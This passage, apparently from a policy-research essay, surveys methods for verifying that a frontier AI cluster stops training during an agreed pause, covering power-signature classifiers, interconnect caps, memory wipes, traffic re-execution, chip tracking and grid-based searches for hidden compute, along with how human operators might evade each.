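A classifier did nearly as well when Kimpson fitted it to recordings from the same chip that included the declared work. It also detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the half-hour of decode. Classifiers that Kimpson fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces did far worse on the new recordings. One was fitted with examples of disguised training, and it labelled every window of declared prefill as training. Another was fitted without those examples, and it accepted nearly all the prefill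 but missed one co-located run completely. The comparison is not clean because Kimpson's recording equipment differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, though both experiments used an H200 and a similar coil. The results suggest that having recordings of the declared work on the monitored chip matters more than which of the two designs is used.

### Why a quiet monitor proves little

The declared-work check depends on the quality of its reference, and Kimpson found that a bad reference can make it fail in two ways. In the first, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work. For example, if the reviewer records only decode and forgets idle time, the monitor is in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip is idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the failure is easy to notice.

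A monitor can fail silently, missing hidden training while raising no alarm on permitted work. In one test, the forest was trained only on decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. The idle windows were unlike the training data, so they scored high and raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, while raising exactly as many alarms on declared decode as the working monitor.

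An operator could also deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the reviewer records the reference. Once training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the check no longer detected the best-hidden run at all. Training in 7% of the recordings used to fit the forest was enough to hide ordinary fine-tuning of a full model. In both cases, the monitor raised no alarms on declared work.

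A reviewer can use a positive control to check that a quiet monitor is working, which means running something that should raise an alarm and seeing whether it does. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of ordinary, undisguised training. The monitor with the misplaced idle recordings flagged 0.17% of those windows, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. But a monitor can pass an easy control and still miss disguised training. When training made up 5% of the threshold recordings, the monitor flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed the best-hidden run entirely. Controls therefore have to resemble the declared work as closely as disguised training would.

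For positive controls during a hold, the reviewer would have to request training on a cluster where training is forbidden. The agreement would need to allow this as an exception, probably with a small model that the reviewer supplies and deletes afterwards. The controls would also need repeating, since a monitor that worked on the first day could stop working after someone moves a cable or updates the serving software.

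While making the reference recordings, the reviewer must control the chips closely enough to rule out training, which is hard to arrange when the operator normally controls them. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead inspections that check each weapon against a reference item, where the difficulty is proving that the reference item is genuine. The reviewer also needs recordings from more than one session. With references drawn from a few minutes of a single decode run, the monitor flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. Whenever the operator adds a new kind of work, the reviewer has to record that too, or the monitor will raise alarms for as long as the work runs.

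### One meter for a whole site

A coil on every chip would be a large installation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask whether a single meter on a site's supply could detect the power rhythm of a large training run. They had no power measurements from such a site, so they simulated them. For training, they used a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In that model, computing fills 55–80% of each cycle. They built the inference part of the simulation themselves and have not checked it against measured power.

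A perfectly regular run would produce a spike at one frequency. Real runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links clog, which smears the spike. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore use a line tracker, a method from sonar that follows a tone as it drifts. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame $j$ it calculates $L_{kj}$, which measures how far the fluctuation at frequency $k$ stands above the typical level in that frame. It then looks for the path through the frames, one frequency $k_j$ per frame, with the highest score:

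$$V = \frac{1}{36}\,\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\sum_{j} L_{k_j j} - \sum_{j} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

The first sum raises the score when a path stays on strong fluctuations, and the second lowers it when the path jumps between frequencies. Training scores high because its beat drifts slowly in frequency, while inference scores low because no single path stays strong for long.

The tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%. Equipment already in place may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs where the rack power supplies average over one second and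 the site logs the result every few seconds.

In the simulations, the operator knew how the detector worked and tried eight categories of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. Irregular work was the important exception, and at its strongest it went undetected in 73% of five-minute windows. A hold gives the reviewer much longer than that, and by combining the windows over a day, Kimpson and colleagues detected 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, however, the evidence did not build up over time, so watching for longer would not have exposed them. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, training disguised this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, which would roughly halve the hidden progress.

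The smallest run tested in the study made up a fifth of the site's peak AI power. An operator who diverted 1,000 of 100,000 chips would use about a hundredth, and nothing in the study suggests that a site-level meter could detect that. Meters on racks or rows would be more likely to detect it, since the hidden job would make up a larger share of the power each one measures.

Some permitted work may also be mistaken for training, because the tracker responds to any slow, regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference, such as bulk evaluation, may produce this kind of cycle. In a further test, every classifier labelled five simulated non-training loads as training. This is a problem for a hold, because bulk evaluation of the paused model may be the main permitted activity. The reviewer could run its tests at agreed times, or on separately metered racks, so that they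 do not hide other work or get mistaken for it.

Power smoothing is a more basic difficulty because operators have a legitimate use for it. Ardestani and colleagues tested software that evens out a training cluster's power draw to protect the grid. It removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%. Energy storage hardware can have a similar effect. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites a comparison by Nvidia in which racks with storage drew about 30% less peak power from the grid, while the power profile at the chips was unchanged. With storage, the reviewer can therefore detect the pulses by putting the meter on the chips' side. Moving the meter does not help with software smoothing, which changes the chips' own draw. But operators usually use software smoothing to counter the synchronised power swings of a large training run, which should not occur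 during a hold, so an agreement could reasonably require them to turn it off.

### What does not yet transfer to a frontier cluster

The detection rates come from conditions far removed from a cluster of 100,000 chips serving the public.

| Study | Hardware | Largest model trained | Did the disguises adapt to the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU types, at most eight chips together | 70 billion parameters | Yes, over five rounds |
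| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 21 billion | No, four fixed categories |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site | 30 million, only to measure the cost of disguise | Partly: the operator knew the detector but used eight set categories |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 168 million | No |

The perfect score on 188 episodes therefore comes from a small model on one chip, with an operator that did not adapt. Kimpson's recordings also leave out diluted low-rank adaptation, the disguise that most reduced detection in the two classifier studies. A state with a frontier cluster could test disguises on its own chips until one worked, and it could probably buy the same coil for those tests.

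The traffic between chips may make a large training run easier for the reviewer to detect. A single chip has no other chip to exchange gradients with, so its power draw changes only slightly over each training cycle. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed an A100's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, and they attribute this partly to the traffic between the chips. A frontier run needs far more of that traffic.

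Permitted work is harder to declare at scale, however. Kimpson's declaration covered one model in three states. A large company serves many models to users whose requests vary by the hour, and it changes its software often. Nobody has tested how quickly the reference would grow, or whether such a varied reference would let training pass as permitted work. This is a serious worry because the margin Kimpson measured was thin.

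None of the four studies covered reinforcement learning either, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for solving tasks. Generating the model's attempts at these tasks is inference and can take up much of the computing, so updates to the model may be further apart than in the runs these studies recorded. A pause near the end of a frontier run could well fall in this stage.

At Kimpson's sampling rate, coils on 100,000 chips would produce about 200 petabytes in 60 days, so equipment beside the racks would have to reduce the recordings to a few numbers. Fitting coils to only a random sample of chips would make this much easier. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were secretly training, coils on 500 randomly chosen chips would have a better than 99% chance of covering at least one of the 1,000. This works only if the operator cannot tell which chips have coils, which might mean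 fitting an identical sealed housing to every chip and leaving most of the housings empty.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to repeat their test with an external meter on real training across many chips, but they do not yet have the hardware. So far, there is good evidence that sensors can recognise training on a few chips, but only a simulation suggests they can do so across a whole site.

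## Can the cluster be restricted so that training is impractical during the hold?

With sensors alone, the operator can still train, and the reviewer has to notice it. The reviewer could instead require changes to the cluster that would make training extremely slow, and then check what leaves the machines. Researchers call this inference-only verification, because the chips can still serve customers but are of little use for training. The main proposals are to limit traffic between racks, erase the machines' memory at intervals, and re-run samples of the declared work.

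### Limiting the traffic between racks

A frontier cluster trains many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips, and the groups must exchange gradients at every step. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each exchange is roughly as large as the model. During inference, the copies don't need to exchange anything. Each group receives prompts and sends back answers, which are small because they are text.

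*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more traffic training needs than serving for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients come to about 1.3 TB. Each group of chips would have to both send and receive that much in a training step of perhaps ten seconds, which is more than 200 GB a second. A group of 72 chips serving the same model produces at most about 10,000 tokens a second per chip, or 1.4 MB a second for the group. Training therefore needs over 100,000 times as much traffic.

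Engineers would disconnect the fast network that links the racks for training and cap the speed of the network that carries prompts and answers. Suppose the cap is 10 MB a second for each rack, and the model has a trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, an update is 1 TB and would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. If the run normally exchanges an update every ten seconds, it would run about 10,000 times slower.

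The cap could probably be lower still. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer estimates an average of 20 KB a second for a rack of 100 chips, based on Google's 480 trillion tokens a month and roughly 3 million chips, and suggests a cap of 100 KB a second. A busy rack running at the peak speed that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume would exceed that cap, so the operator might have to spread its customers over more racks.

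Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on two servers, each with two A100 chips. Training moved 2–3 GB a second between the servers, while text inference moved about 10 KB. Generating an image every two seconds caused peaks of about 700 KB a second. Video caused less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. A cap of 1 MB a second would have allowed all of this inference while making the training runs impractically slow.

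Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so the reviewer would need to allow an exception, such as a fast one-way connection from a server that holds only approved weights. The prototype also measured traffic with software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe such measurements as trivial to spoof. They point to a separate prototype by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, that enforces the limit on network cards with their own processors. Against a hostile state, the reviewer would need a limiter that the operator cannot reprogram and some assurance that no other cable bypasses it.

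### Training that needs less traffic

Some training methods need far fewer exchanges because each group trains its copy separately for many steps before sharing a summary of how its weights have changed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the best-known method, DiLoCo, with one exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still appeared as bursts of 150–200 MB a second, which their prototype monitor flagged. An operator could avoid such bursts by sending the data slowly, so the monitor has a second alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. At that rate, a 1 TB update would take three weeks.

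Compression weakens the limit further. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained as 20 separate copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Compression shrank each update to 1/146 of the size it would have at four bytes per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model, the same compression would give an update of about 27 GB. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy would train for five minutes and then spend 46 minutes sending its update at 10 MB a second. Training would be about 10 times slower than normal, rather than 10,000 times.

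| Cap per rack | Time to send a full 1 TB update | Time to send a 27 GB compressed update | Slowdown with compression | Progress possible in a 60-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 46 minutes | 10 times | 6 days |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 7.6 hours | 90 times | 16 hours |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 3.2 days | 900 times | 1.6 hours |

The last column assumes that every chip in the cluster trains and none serves customers, which would be hard to hide. It also assumes that the method works as well at frontier scale. The same method matched ordinary training in a smaller experiment, which used 16 copies of a model with 2 billion parameters. But a frontier cluster would need thousands of copies, and Covenant-72B has no ordinary training run to compare it with. An operator could, however, lose less time by exchanging updates less often than every 30 steps, though the model might be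 somewhat worse. A cap of 10 MB a second therefore looks too loose for a long hold, while 100 KB a second leaves a wide margin.

A cap on the links between racks, however tight, does not prevent small experiments inside a single rack. Clymer points out that a company could train thousands of small models in parallel and move only the results.

### Wiping the memory

Low-communication training depends on each rack keeping its own altered copy of the model between exchanges. Regular memory wipes would erase that copy. After each wipe, the operator would reload approved weights through the fast one-way connection, and all other data would have to enter through the capped link. At 100 KB a second, at most 8.6 GB of new data could enter between daily wipes, less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight. The 27 GB update in the example could not leave the rack between wipes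 either. After every wipe, a hidden run would also have to reload everything it had learned since the hold began, and that amount would keep growing.

The reviewer needs proof that the operator erased the memory. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes Amodo's first experiments with a method called proof of secure erasure. The reviewer sends a short random key, from which the operator's machine calculates enough values to fill its whole memory. The reviewer then asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. If the machine has kept something else in one of those locations, it must recalculate the missing value before the deadline.

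To make recalculation slow, each value depends on several others:

$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big)$$

Here $L(n)$ is the value for location $n$, $H$ is a hash function, $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the locations it depends on, and $\|$ means joining the data end to end. The proof holds if recalculating a missing value takes more hashes than the machine can compute before the deadline. In Amodo's test, the processor could compute about 41 million hashes a second, or 41,000 within the assumed one-millisecond deadline. Amodo therefore arranged the dependencies so that recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

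Amodo's account is more hopeful than the two figures that discussions of memory wipes often cite from this work, which are that a wipe takes about 24 hours and that it leaves more than 100 TB untouched. The 24-hour figure is extrapolated from one ordinary 1 TB drive, which slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB and took about 95 minutes to fill. At that speed, the 15 TB of drives in a GB200 system, a recent Nvidia server, would take about a day. Wiping one of the system's compute trays without its drives would take 43 minutes, according to samdorey's estimate, which scales up from tests on H200 hardware.

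The 100 TB figure comes from a reader who took Amodo's estimates of the spare memory that drives normally hide from the computer and added them up for a whole rack. samdorey does not report this figure and expects less than 1 GiB in total to escape once the machine runs a minimal operating system, but the 1 GiB estimate seems to concern the operating system and drivers rather than drives that an operator has reprogrammed. Moving all the drives out of the racks would avoid both problems. Amodo has not yet worked out what such a data centre would look like.

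Even 1 GiB might matter. Clymer calculates that a 1 GB model would fit in 0.005% of the memory of a 100-chip rack, so a wipe should cover more than 99.99% of it. Clymer would also like wipes every few minutes, because an operator might divide a model into parts small enough to send to different racks quickly. Wipes can't be that frequent if each one takes 43 minutes, but a daily wipe of that length would take up only 3% of the rack's time.

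During a hold, wipes would also clear leftover copies of the training state from the racks. The operator still needs one complete copy to resume the run, so the agreement would have to require that this copy be kept in separate storage that the operator cannot use unobserved.

### Recording the traffic and re-running samples

A cap limits how much data leaves a rack but not what the data is. To check the content, Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes network taps combined with re-execution. The design assumes two rival states, each of which suspects the other's chips and software. For inference, it surrounds groups of a few hundred chips with a monitored boundary, so that the heaviest traffic stays inside and every link across the boundary passes through a tap. An audit would then go as follows:

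1. **Capture.** The tap copies everything that crosses the boundary and calculates a hash of each batch of data. The tap is deliberately simple and does not interpret the data.
2. **Commitment.** Only the hashes go to the reviewer. They commit the operator to the exact traffic without revealing it. The operator receives the same hashes through a split in the optical fibre, and can confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else.
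3. **Storage.** The operator keeps the original data and writes a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as a particular answer to a customer.
4. **Challenge.** The reviewer later picks some hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching data into a sealed auditing room inside its own facility.
5. **Re-execution.** Computers that belong to different parties each check the data against the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded input, and compare the output with the recorded one. They also check whether the work was allowed.
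6. **Release.** If the computers agree, a minimal result leaves the room, by default just the hashes that passed.

If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. A mismatch in the output is harder to interpret, because false records, undeclared work or a technical fault could cause it.

Faults would be common if repeated runs naturally gave different results. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly, and the order depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. Cankaya's solution is to record the number of requests along with the chip model, software and exact weights. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, provide some evidence that exact agreement is practical. They got the separate programs for generating text and for training to compute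 identical probabilities for every token, which slowed generation by 8.7%.

The reviewer needs to re-run only a small sample. If it re-runs a fraction $f$ of all jobs, and $m$ jobs would fail the check, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^m.$$

A reviewer with 1% of the site's computing power, used one-tenth as efficiently, could re-run about 0.1% of the jobs. It would have a 63% chance of catching an operator that cheated on 1,000 jobs, and a 95% chance if the operator cheated on 3,000. A large company receives many millions of customer requests, so 1,000 or 3,000 jobs is a small amount of cheating, as long as the operator cannot do much with each job.

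Re-execution also makes the traffic cap more effective. Clymer estimates that current prototypes cannot fully check about 1% of output. If an operator could hide data only in that 1%, a cap of 100 KB a second would leave it 1 KB a second, and sending the 27 GB update would take more than 300 days. But re-running declared outputs cannot reveal a hidden job whose results stay inside the boundary, which is partly why Cankaya includes memory wipes in the design.

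Besides prompts and answers, a real data centre carries a lot of other traffic, such as engineers' logins to fix machines, file transfers and monitoring reports. Cankaya lists the make-up of this traffic as an open question, and doesn't yet know how much of it an operator could make fully reproducible. Data could be hidden in any traffic that remains unexplained.

### Setting a maximum size for each job

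Even an exact re-run shows only that a program produced a certain output, so the reviewer must still decide whether that program was training. Allowing only approved models and code would settle this, but the operator may not want to expose its code to a rival's computers.

Reuter and co-authors (2026) propose judging jobs by their size instead. The operator commits to a fixed package $P$ that contains the model's weights and the inference code. It then has to account for all its traffic as separate jobs, each with an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, such that

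$$y_i = P(x_i), \qquad |x_i| \le a, \qquad |y_i| \le b, \qquad \text{compute}(x_i) \le c.$$

The limits $a$, $b$ and $c$ allow ordinary requests but are far too small for a training run. A prompt of a million tokens is about 2 MB. Training on a trillion tokens would need about a million times as much input and computation.

An operator might try to divide the training into jobs that respect the limits. But each job would need the current training state as part of its input, because the fixed package contains only the original weights. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, that state would be roughly 10–20 TB. The operator could shrink it in various ways, but would have to make it 5–10 million times smaller to fit in the 2 MB prompt.

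The reviewer can check these limits without knowing what $P$ does, so the re-execution could run on hardware that the operator trusts. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually serve the same purpose. But the argument works only if $P$ stays fixed. If the operator could replace the package every day without approval, it could train a little elsewhere and load the new weights each time.

### Reinforcement learning

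All these methods rely on training and inference being very different. The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, the stage that a late hold is likely to interrupt, because much of the work is the model attempting tasks, which is inference.

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released in October, he puts pretraining at under 4.1 million chip-hours and reinforcement learning at about 7.1 million. He also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

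The machines that generate attempts and those that update the weights do not have to wait for each other. Shen and colleagues describe a method in which both work continuously, so the model learns from attempts by slightly older versions of itself. In tasks that involved using software tools, it could still learn from attempts that were 64 updates old. Shen and colleagues wanted to speed up training, but their result also means a slow connection between the two groups of machines need not stop training.

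Clymer considers an operator that uses its declared machines to generate attempts and a small amount of undeclared compute, perhaps 5% of its total, to update the weights. The declared machines would exchange text rather than gradients. The operator would still have to get new weights into those machines and bring the attempts out past the taps, even though an unapproved model had produced them. Clymer thinks the weaknesses in current prototypes would probably allow both. To be confident of slowing training substantially, Clymer would want a reviewer to meet at least one of three thresholds, none of which any prototype had reached:

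| Measure | Clymer's threshold | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that declared work fills the chips' computing capacity or memory | More than 95% accounted for | No robust demonstration |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for each wipe, without drives |
| Output that could hide undeclared work | Less than 0.01% | About 1% in prototypes |

Clymer later became more optimistic, saying that the first and third measures are probably workable and that someone would probably build prototypes of some of them within months. The thresholds also apply only to current training methods. Clymer expects working around them to take at least a year, unless powerful AI does much of the research.

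Better taps would not stop the held model from generating training data for use after the hold. In reinforcement learning, that data would be saved attempts at training tasks. Every output would pass re-execution because an approved model produced it.

Stockpiling attempts during the hold would give the operator only a limited advantage, because the attempts would become outdated as the weights changed after training resumed. If attempts are useful for only about 64 updates, most of a 60-day stock would be too old for ordinary reinforcement learning. The operator could still fine-tune the model on the best attempts, a step Lambert lists in the recipe for DeepSeek-R1. The simplest remedy would be to let the held model run only for the reviewer's tests and to serve customers with older models. Re-execution could enforce this rule, since it checks which model produced each output.

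### Should inference-only verification come first?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, favours this approach in Plan A, the central proposal of its AI 2040 project. Plan A would first verify that chips are doing only inference, and later verify permitted training. This would let a general pause on training begin before anyone knew how to check training itself, while most AI services kept running.

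Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into this approach. Lui does not call the work useless or argue for moving straight to training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum amount of computation. Lui considers training verification technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

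For hold points, Lui's warning seems right. Inference-only verification suits the hold itself, when training is forbidden, but the cluster trains before and after each hold. On release, the operator has to reconnect the fast network and lift the caps, at the moment when the reviewer most needs to know which weights the cluster is loading. Checking the resumed run means re-executing training steps, and Cankaya notes that monitoring training requires either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps that can handle the much heavier traffic inside it.

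The time needed to convert a cluster also matters more for a short hold. A few weeks spent removing cables and installing taps would matter little in a pause of several years, but in a 14-day hold the conversion could take longer than the evaluation. An agreement with regular hold points would probably need permanent taps and limiters, with the fast network on switches that the reviewer can seal.

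None of this equipment is ready for this use. Cankaya has not yet established whether simple optical splitters work reliably at the speeds of modern data-centre links, or how to install and power the taps securely. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot under construction that combines taps with re-execution on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. The AI Futures Project says in its suggestions for further work on *Plan A* that parts of the inference-only equipment are in progress but need more work. Its most recent proposal starts with audited compute reports, which are simpler and which Lifland recommends as a first step.

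*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. David acknowledges not being an expert, but the gaps that Clymer and Cankaya list support the same conclusion. If a hold began this month, a reviewer who distrusted the operator would have good reason to ask for most of the cluster to be switched off.

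## Could the run have continued on other machines?

A reviewer who has the cluster switched off and confirms that it stayed off can rule out training on those chips. But anyone with a copy of the training state and enough other chips could have continued the run elsewhere.

The reviewer can try to stop a copy of the training state from leaving the site, and to limit the undeclared compute (chips the reviewer does not know about or cannot monitor) that could use it. Limiting the compute is more promising, because a training state fits on one large drive, while 20,000 chips need a large building and about 30 MW of power.

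### Stopping the copy

If all data leaving the site must pass through a link capped at 10 MB a second, sending the full training state of a trillion-parameter model, about 15 TB, would take about 17 days. Sending only the weights, at one byte per parameter, would take about 28 hours. Since an operator can resume from the weights with a fresh optimiser, 28 hours is the safer figure to plan around.

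The cap has to apply to the site as a whole. Caps on each rack, which slow training inside the cluster, are much less effective here because each rack can send a different piece. A thousand racks sending 10 MB a second each could send all 15 TB in 25 minutes.

A tight cap on the site's outbound traffic conflicts with serving customers. Based on the traffic estimate in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, 100,000 chips serving customers would send about 20 MB a second. An operator who hid the weights in a tenth of that traffic would get them out in six days. The reviewer therefore has to check what the traffic contains. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting hashing taps, like those in Cankaya's design, on every data-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. It also proposes a gateway to remove hidden signals that the hashes would miss.

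None of this applies to a drive carried out in someone's bag. To prevent that, the reviewer would need an inventory of every drive, searches at the exits, and a rule that the operator destroys failed drives on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer. A cluster of 12,500 eight-chip servers probably has tens of thousands of drives, and the operator needs to get only one past the reviewer.

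None of these limits affect copies made before the hold. An operator who knows when the hold will begin can copy the latest checkpoint the day before, and may have done so anyway as a backup against fire or hardware failure. Limits that applied from the first day of the run would help somewhat, but at 10 MB a second the copied weights would still be only about a day out of date. A cautious reviewer should probably assume that a copy exists and focus on the chips.

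### Counting chips

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a registry could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

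Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to smaller firms that investigators could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres, built from satellite images and permits, covered only 15% of the total.

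Smuggling under US export controls gives some idea of how much a tracking system can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on indictments and reports of missing chips, and the other on the number and size of sellers in China. The greatest uncertainty in the first is how many diversions go undetected; Epoch AI's median guess is that a quarter are detected.

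Some of the cases are large. Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse a cofounder of Supermicro, a server maker, of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. The cofounder has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI also cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia's own check found equipment equivalent to about 86,000.

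The 3% figure shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can leave the legal supply chain while a government is trying to prevent it. It is not an estimate of what would stay hidden during a hold, because those chips are spread among many buyers and an agreement that included China would require it to declare them.

Future chips might support location checks. A trusted server would send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. A chip that stopped replying would also attract attention. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends this approach but notes that current hardware lacks the mechanism, and many existing chips cannot be upgraded to add it. An operator could keep using those chips for years.

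### Looking for the building

Large sites are visible from space, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW and need either an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. That is unusual for a building of around 2,000 square metres. They cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four below that size. Infrared images could also help in principle, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat.

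Electricity records are less conclusive at this size. A utility would notice a steady 10 MW load, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads, so the load alone does not identify an AI site. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the installation fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive power signature from outside.

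These limits assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out that a state actively concealing its facilities has 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. They also warn that the 10 MW threshold rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Searching the power grid

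Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considers a hidden run split into "islands" that each train their own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. The smallest island has 16 H100s, about the most that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each chip uses about 1 kW, including its share of the server's power, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling. The island draws about 26 kW in total, as much as 20 American households, which practically rules out hosting it in a home.

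An island on its own meter stands out because it runs around the clock. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night, while an island's is close to 1. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9, so inspectors could visit every building above that level.

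The grid operator can also look for an island that bypasses its meter. The power entering a branch of the grid must equal the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so a persistent gap suggests an unmetered load. On data from the Caltech campus, the noise in this balance was 3.6–5.3 kW, so switching on a 26 kW island would produce a step five to seven times larger. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used a similar method against cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 such sites existed at the peak, each drawing 20–40 kW. BC Hydro cut annual theft by more than 80%.

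A careful operator would instead put the island behind the meter of a large, willing host. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the island, and accepts that meters cannot detect these cases directly. The remaining option is random inspection. If $m$ islands are spread among $N$ possible hosts, and $m$ is neither tiny nor a large part of $N$, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is roughly

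$$n \approx \frac{3N}{m}.$$

The table applies Parshall's US figures to a network of 21,000 to 25,000 chips, enough to do $10^{27}$ operations in two years.

| Chips per island | Power per island | Possible hosts | Islands needed | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 kW | 235,000 | 1,313 | 530 |
| 128 | 0.2 MW | about 21,000 | 174 | 360 |
| 2,048 | 3.3 MW | about 700 | 12 | 150 |

An operator could hide small islands in many more places, but would also need many more of them to continue the run. Inspectors who do not know the island size need more visits, about 1,600 in Parshall's worst case.

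Parshall allows two years for these visits, but during a hold inspectors would have only weeks. Making 1,600 visits in 60 days would take about 27 a day, fewer than the roughly 82 a day that the US workplace safety agency makes. Smaller networks are harder to find, and locating one of 131 networks with 16 chips each would take about 5,300 visits, or 88 a day. However, those networks would contain only about 2,100 chips in total, which in 60 days could do at most 1.3 days of a 100,000-chip run's training.

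This is encouraging for a government searching its own territory, but much less so for a foreign reviewer. Parshall assumes that the grid data is trustworthy and that every visit to a host finds the island, and leaves out power generated off the grid. A state hiding a run could falsify the data, warn the hosts and build its own generators. The figures also cover only the United States, and the operator might put the chips elsewhere.

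### Spreading the run over many small sites

Rahman tests how far an operator could get with islands below the draft treaty's compute limit, connected by ordinary 100-megabit internet links. The simulator multiplies the raw computation by an efficiency factor $\eta$, which is the product of four numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\eta = s\,c\,a\,p$$

The factor $s$ accounts for the loss from exchanging updates less often, usually 2–10%, and $c$ for the loss from compressing them, about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from $a$, which falls as low as 0.15 because many copies trained on different data diverge and do not average well. The last number, $p$, applies only when one copy of the model is split across several sites.

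With a time limit of 740 days, two sites and $1.6 million of hardware are enough for $10^{24}$ operations, the most that the draft treaty would allow in a training run. Larger runs become expensive quickly:

| Training operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations one data centre would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 34 | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
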